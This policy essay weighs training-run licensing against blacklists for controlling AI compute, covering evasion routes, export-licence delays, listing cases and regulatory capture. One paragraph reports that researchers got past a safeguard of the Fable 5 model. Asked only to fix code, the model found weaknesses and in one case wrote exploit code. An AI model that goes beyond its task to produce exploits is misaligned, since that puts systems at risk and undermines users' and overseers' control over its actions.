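The gun results are more favourable to licensing than one might expect, because gun permits are easy to evade. Americans own hundreds of millions of guns, and a person without a permit can often get a gun from a friend, a thief or another state. If permits still reduced homicides, it was because many dangerous people did not make the effort to get around them. A company planning a training run worth tens of millions of dollars will make much more effort than somebody who buys a pistol in anger. The gun studies therefore provide little evidence about the best-financed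 evaders, but they do suggest that licensing can stop careless or half-hearted ones even when it can be evaded.

### Honest developers who stay small or move abroad

A threshold changes the behaviour of people who don't intend to break the law. After the October 2022 US export controls, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its chips with connections to other chips slow enough to stay within the limits. These sales were legal until the United States changed the limits a year later to cover both chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

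Developers could likewise design models to stay under a compute threshold. If a licence takes three months and a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP doesn't need one, a company may choose the smaller run and look for other ways to improve the model. The threshold still reduces the danger if the resulting model is less capable, but it fails if the model is just as capable.

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, examine how this could happen under the EU AI Act and the now revoked US executive order of 2023. They quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a threshold encourages companies to fit their models under it "without necessarily making those models less dangerous". Their remedy is to count computing that the laws leave out or treat unclearly:

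- *Further training.* US rules should count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the computing used in the original training.
- *Reuse of an existing model.* When a developer uses one model to help train another, regulators should allow for a saving of up to a factor of ten.
- *Expansion of a smaller model.* Regulators should allow for a saving of 20–76%.
- *Computing used to run the model.* Regulators should take it into account, because a developer can partly replace training with more computing at the time of use.

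Under the second proposal, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP and the help of another model could count as 2 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold. That would close a gap, but it would also affect many small companies that build on existing models for ordinary commercial reasons. Pistillo and Villalobos accept that their figures are rough, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. The last proposal would be particularly hard to put into a training licence, since the authority has to decide before anyone has used the model.

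A developer can also move its training to another country. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy would move to countries with looser rules, which could weaken US companies over time. They were writing about screening, but the argument applies more strongly to licensing because it gives every developer above the threshold a reason to move, including those that would certainly receive a licence. Under a blacklist, only listed parties and people who dislike answering questions have a reason to move. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait with 10,000 idle chips costs $14.4 million. If running the job in another country adds less than that to the bill, an honest company with no other use for its chips during the wait saves money by going.

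A developer that moves training abroad needs a foreign provider with enough free chips, and it may have to protect its model from theft in a less secure place. Governments can also act beyond their borders. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States first seek agreement with its partners, and say it could ultimately withhold chips from countries and companies that do not cooperate. They propose an intergovernmental body to align standards, similar to the one that sets rules against money laundering. Governments could instead require approval to release a model, wherever the developer trained it.

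### How hard is it to get computing without a licence?

The routes compare as follows. The penalties are those that exist now, since no country licenses large training runs.

| Route | Rule it defeats | Cost of hiding | Chance of detection | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New company or intermediary | Blacklist | Small | Low until somebody traces the owners | Up to 20 years in prison under US export law, and a place on the blacklist |
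| Renting in a country without the rule | Either | Little or none | Does not matter where renting is legal | None where it is legal |
| Splitting a run between small sites | Training licence | $1.6 million to $3.8 billion in hardware, by Rahman's estimates | Grows with the number of sites and staff | Would depend on the licensing law |
| Hidden data centre | Training licence | Unknown; grows with size | High above 10 megawatts unless the owner hides it well, low below | Would depend on the licensing law |

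Suppose that evaders face a 20% chance of being caught and would then lose $50 million, and that setting up a shell company costs $100,000 (all three figures are invented). Evading a blacklist then makes sense if the computing is worth more than $10.1 million to the evader. Splitting a 10^25 FLOP run adds about $20 million to its cost, so evading a licence rule with that threshold makes sense only if the computing is worth more than about $30 million. With a 10^24 FLOP threshold, it needs to be worth at most $11.6 million, so the two rules are about equally easy to evade.

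Licensing is stronger against evasion than a blacklist only if compute is hard to obtain without a licence. If an evader can rent chips elsewhere, hiding takes almost no effort and licensing loses its advantage, while honest developers still have to wait. Supporters and critics of licensing can agree on this and still disagree about whether unlicensed compute is, or could become, hard to obtain.

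The cases in Malaysia and Indonesia involved tens of thousands of chips, most of them apparently rented in ways companies understood to be legal. Smuggling adds to the supply. Authorities have charged a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. If each held eight chips, a common arrangement, that would be more than 7,000 chips.

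Supporters of licensing have a good argument that it could become harder to evade. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced AI chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and one makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. If governments tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, an evader would be left with older chips and whatever it could steal. Chips that enforce their own licences would also help, but Rahman notes that current hardware lacks the mechanisms to do this and that owners often cannot add them later.

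Tracking chips helps a blacklist less than it helps licensing. Even if officials knew the location of every chip, a listed company could still rent some through a front company whose owners nobody had traced. Under licensing with complete tracking, the front company would also need an examiner's approval.

How soon tracking could make a difference depends on two opposing trends. Unregistered chips would wear out and fall behind newer ones, but better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, keeping old chips useful for longer. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking of new chips to remain fairly effective as the threshold falls, and the search for hidden chips to fail first.

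## Who decides: the list-keeper and the licensing authority

Even if governments could track every chip, someone would still have to judge the customers. The list-keeper and the licensing authority might employ similar officials and review similar files, but they work under different rules.

| | List-keeper | Licensing authority |
|---|---|---|
| What it must prove | That it has a reason to stop a named party | Usually nothing at first, because the applicant has to make its case |
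| What its silence means | The party gets its computing | The party waits |
| Who bears a delay | The public, if the party is dangerous | The applicant and its future users |
| What it needs to know | The party's conduct and links, often from secret sources | The applicant's plans, mostly from the applicant |
| How a party challenges it | It petitions or sues, usually while the restrictions stay in force | It appeals or sues, usually while the run stays on hold |

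The burden of proof matters most when nobody can tell whether a developer is dangerous. Suppose a government considers 100 developers and can show that 2 are dangerous, while 60 can show that their plans are safe (invented figures). A list-keeper would block the 2, and a licensing authority would approve only the 60. The other 38 would get their chips under a blacklist but not under licensing, on the same evidence.

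A licensing authority can find out more than a list-keeper, because it can withhold a license until the applicant answers its questions. But the applicant knows much more about its models than the examiner does, and it has a motive to leave out whatever looks bad. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) argued for an agency that could block unsafe models, as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. He also conceded that regulators often lack the information they need, which can make regulation both ineffective and burdensome.

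### How a party gets on a list and off it

A committee of officials from several US departments decides who goes on the Entity List. It needs reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a party has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. The committee can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), a removal request takes about 15 hours to prepare, compared with half an hour for an ordinary licence application. Congress has exempted these decisions from the usual public consultation and from most of the usual court review.

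Other US lists are easier to challenge. In January 2021 the Defense Department listed the phone maker Xiaomi as a company with links to the Chinese military, which would have stopped Americans from investing in it. A federal judge suspended the listing two months later because the evidence was weak. The evidence included Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI, and a state award to its founder. The department removed Xiaomi from the list that May.

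In October 2001 a committee of the United Nations Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, to its list of people linked to al-Qaida, and the European Union froze his assets within days. Nobody showed Kadi the evidence, and no court could review the committee's decision. At the time, a listed person could petition the committee only by persuading a government to do it for him.

Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the freeze as it applied to him, because the EU had neither told him the reasons nor given him a hearing. The EU then sent him a summary of the reasons and froze his assets again. In 2013 the court ruled against the second freeze. It held that the authorities had to show that at least one of their reasons was well founded, and it found that one reason was too vague and that no evidence supported the others. The UN had already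 removed him from its list in October 2012, eleven years after adding him.

Under pressure from cases like this, the Security Council created the post of Ombudsperson in December 2009. This independent official collects information from governments, talks to the listed person and judges whether the listing still has a reasonable and credible basis. At first the Ombudsperson could only report to the committee, and all 15 members had to agree before a name came off the list. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off after 60 days unless all 15 members agree to keep it or one of them takes the case to the full Security Council.

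By the early 2020s the Ombudsperson's office had completed around 90 cases, and roughly seven in ten ended in removal. The rest of the list is probably more accurate than that rate suggests, because people with a good case are more likely to petition, and some of those removed had been rightly listed but had since changed. Still, many people had stayed on the list without good reason until someone outside the committee reviewed their files.

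A list-keeper can also change how much a whole list restricts. The Affiliates Rule, which would extend the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones, was due to return in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security postponed it to 10 January 2027, the date to which the United States and China had extended their trade truce. Whether thousands of companies face restrictions therefore depends partly on trade talks. Officials can also license sales to listed companies, and how often they do so has varied between administrations. The bureau's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 counts over 2,100 such licences under President Biden, compared with 16 new ones between April and December 2025.

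### How long US export licences take

The same bureau runs the licensing system most like a future one for training runs. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, it has nine days for a first look at an application and can then consult other departments, which have 30 days to reply. If they disagree, the case goes to a committee and sometimes to a second one. The bureau must decide an application or refer it to the president within 90 days of receiving it. The count of days pauses only in a few situations, such as while the applicant answers a question.

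In fiscal 2023 the bureau processed nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports. The average rose to 60 days in 2024 and 62 days in 2025, when the bureau processed about 30,500. The bureau points out that this is well within the 90-day limit and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work.

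Chip companies reported longer waits. Members of the Semiconductor Industry Association waited an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025, even for exports to allies such as Canada and Japan. CSIS, a Washington think tank, surveyed exporters in early 2026, and 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Companies that mainly export to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, two-thirds of them in the chip industry, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to reply.

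Part of the gap may arise because the bureau's average covers only the applications it has processed. If an agency decides 90 easy applications in 30 days each and leaves 10 difficult ones undecided, its average is 30 days. The bureau does seem to have left some applications undecided. Several companies told CSIS that it was holding applications for China until its leaders decided on a policy. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (August 2026) reported that some had been pending for one to two years. Only 30% of the companies surveyed thought that the bureau largely followed its own procedures and timelines.

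Staff losses probably contributed. The Commerce Department has lost roughly 20% of its staff, according to a letter the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in July, and Tom's Hardware reports a similar loss among the bureau's licensing staff. Before these losses, Congress had increased the bureau's funded positions from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO also found that the bureau had never assessed how many positions it would need in the long run.

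These delays now matter for compute because the November 2026 rule gives existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence from the same bureau. If reviews still take 180 days, some centres will have to cut off customers even though no official has decided to refuse them. Delay also favours companies with connections. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired lawyers who knew people at the bureau just to learn the status of an application.

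A training authority would receive dozens of applications a year instead of 30,000, so it could avoid much of this. But each review would be harder, and losing a few specialists would hurt it more.

### When chemicals needed an answer

Until Congress changed the rule in 2016, the 1976 US chemicals law let a company start making a new chemical if it gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days' notice and the EPA did nothing. By the mid-2000s, companies had sent about 32,000 notices, and the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the chemicals they covered. It often knew little about the others because the law did not require companies to test a chemical before sending a notice.

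Since June 2016 the EPA has had to decide on each new chemical before a company may start making it. It has 90 days, which it can extend to 180. If it misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee, but the company still has to wait.

The change also applied to notices already under review. More than 600 were waiting by early 2017, roughly twice the usual number. The EPA announced that August that it had cleared the backlog, but the delays came back. GAO reported in 2023 that the agency had finished less than a tenth of its reviews within 90 days since 2017.

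The delays did not always make people safer. The 1976 law let about 62,000 existing chemicals stay on the market, so companies could keep selling them while possible replacements, some meant to be less harmful, waited for review. A licensing requirement for training could have the same effect if it kept people on an older model with weaker safeguards. In 2021, several EPA scientists complained that managers had pressed them to play down hazards so that notices would move faster.

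The days that reviews took are much easier to count than the illnesses they prevented, so the record shows the costs of the 2016 law better than its benefits. It does show that Congress can make an agency's failure to answer count as a refusal much faster than the agency can hire people to answer.

### Ways to get an answer in time

A deadline helps only if something happens when the authority misses it. One option is to treat silence as approval. In the United States, a company may begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objects. The three-day rule that let the Charleston gun sale go through works the same way.

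Approving applications automatically when the authority misses its deadline shifts the burden of delay back to the public. If the invented authority, which has 43 examiners for 34 runs a year, lost a fifth of its staff, it could review only about 27. Without automatic approval, seven developers would be waiting after one year, and a new applicant would wait three months before its review began. With automatic approval, seven runs would start without a full review, probably including the hardest cases, since those take longest to judge.

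Examiners may also hurry as a deadline approaches. A 2008 study by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved shortly before its deadlines later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the data, and the size of the effect remains contested.

Another remedy is to charge applicants fees and use the money to hire staff. The FDA has charged drug companies since 1992, and its review times roughly halved in the following decade. A developer that loses $4.8 million a day while 100,000 chips stand idle would save money by paying a fee of several million dollars if it shortened the review by a week. But an agency funded by fees depends financially on the companies it examines.

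A provisional licence would let a developer start while the review continues. The authority could cap the run at the size of the largest run it has already approved, and the provider would stop it there if the full licence had not been granted. Up to that point, the run would probably be no more dangerous than earlier ones, unless the developer had better algorithms. But officials may find it harder to refuse a run on which a company has already spent $50 million.

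Publishing licensing delays costs much less. Congress Docket describes a House bill that would require the Bureau of Industry and Security to report how many license applications have been pending for 90 days or more, and why.

### One gatekeeper for a general-purpose technology

A fast authority could still have too much power. Ball called a licensing regime "too deep a concentration of power over too fundamental and diffuse a technology" and expected political pressure from both the AI industry and groups that oppose AI. An authority that decides who may train advanced AI would influence most industries, whereas somebody who controls access to steel or medicine controls only one.

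The licensing authority could also use that influence for other purposes. According to Tom's Hardware, the licences that let Nvidia and Cerebras send chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia required the buyers to match the value with investment in the United States. That requirement has little to do with whether it is safe for the buyers to have the chips.

The companies that the authority regulates may come to control it, which economists call *capture*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, makes this argument against Amodei's proposals. He thinks the established laboratories, which can afford large legal teams, would write the rules and shut out new competitors. He also complains that Amodei has written at length about how to make AI trustworthy, but not about how to make the officials who could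 switch it off trustworthy.

The industry could capture an authority without any corruption, because most people who can judge a training plan work for AI companies or used to. The FAA, the regulator Amodei takes as a model, shows the danger. It let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes.

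Officials can also use such power when no licensing law exists. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, under export controls days after their launch, according to the news site TechCentral. Researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. In Anthropic's account, they only asked the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It found weaknesses and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic argued that less capable rival models could do the same, but it had to switch off both models worldwide. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block* dates the halt to 12 June. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July.

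Anthropic complained that its negotiations with the government had followed no rules or playbook. Nobody had published a test that the models had failed, and the company's only quick remedy was to persuade the people who had stopped it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the order had become "a standing policy tool" against any company that becomes inconvenient.

The halt supports Ball's fear about how officials use such power. It also weakens his case against a licensing body, since the government could stop a company without one and without published criteria. A licensing law would help only if it replaced the older export-control power. Otherwise, officials would have two ways to stop a model. But if the models had been as dangerous as officials feared, halting them within days would have been better than following a fair procedure that took months.

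### Published criteria, judges and several bodies

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for published criteria a month after the halt. He wants a standards body that the AI companies pay for and the government oversees, much like the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Most of its board would be independent experts. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and later they would have to pass its tests to sell in the United States.

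Under that plan, as TechCentral notes, the body would have tested Fable 5 against a published protocol before release, and Anthropic would have fixed later flaws through an orderly process. The government would keep its export-control powers. A developer can also train a model to pass published tests. Such tests would be of little use for a training licence, which is decided before the model exists.

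Anthropic proposed that a judge decide. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

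The draft reverses the burden of proof that Anthropic faced in June. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators who examine the model. The judge would also have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

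The word "imminent" could matter even more. In the earlier example with 100,000 idle chips, a delay was worthwhile if about one run in 6,900 would cause $1 trillion in damage, but the government could hardly persuade a judge that such a risk is imminent. The draft would therefore protect companies well against arbitrary officials, but it would protect the public only when the danger is already fairly clear.

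Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would certify themselves and could take payment from the companies they examine. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least troublesome audits at the lowest price. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that would let the government halt dangerous models. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the framework behind the draft covers a developer only if it builds very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research. That partly answers Le Pogam, because a start-up would face none of these duties until it was that large.

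After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the draft's wording on state laws. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) also outlined a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments before training. According to Hot Air's summary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), the government could block both release and internal training, subject to "a defined administrative process". Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one, unless an agency extends the wait. If the agency did nothing, the developer could go ahead.

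None of these proposals is law. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but it is still unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Another reply to Ball is to divide the power between several bodies, and his own network of private inspectors is one version of this. The effect depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose that three bodies each refuse 5% of safe runs and approve half of the dangerous ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If all three must approve, they stop about 14% of safe runs and let through 12.5% of dangerous ones. If one approval is enough, they stop almost no safe runs but let through 87.5% of dangerous ones, because developers can try each body in turn. Splitting the power therefore limits any one body's influence but leads to either more refusals or much weaker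 control.

An international authority could keep any one government from using licensing for its own ends, and would make it harder for developers to escape the rules by moving abroad. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, points out that international banking standards worked because countries that ignored them faced a real penalty. But no court would automatically have the power to review such an authority's decisions. The committee that listed Kadi was international, and he needed a European court to get a hearing. Any treaty that created a licensing authority would have to include something like the Ombudsperson from the start, with much shorter deadlines.

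### Can such an authority exist?

Much of the case for licensing depends on whether a government can create an authority that is competent, fast and open to challenge. These qualities conflict. Competent examiners need time, and they mostly come from the industry. Courts need written reasons and evidence, which take time to produce and may reveal a company's secrets or an intelligence source.

Both sides can cite the records of existing agencies. In 2023 the export bureau handled 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days each. It had many more cases than a training authority would, and less money was at stake in each. Two years later, under the same law, the bureau was much slower, after it had lost staff and its leaders had reportedly held back whole groups of applications. Supporters of licensing can conclude that good staffing and firm deadlines would be enough. Opponents can reply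 that no law guarantees either for long, and that developers would have no other way to get their chips.

Someone who thinks such an authority cannot exist may want governments to ban all large runs, as Scher and colleagues do, rather than use a blacklist.
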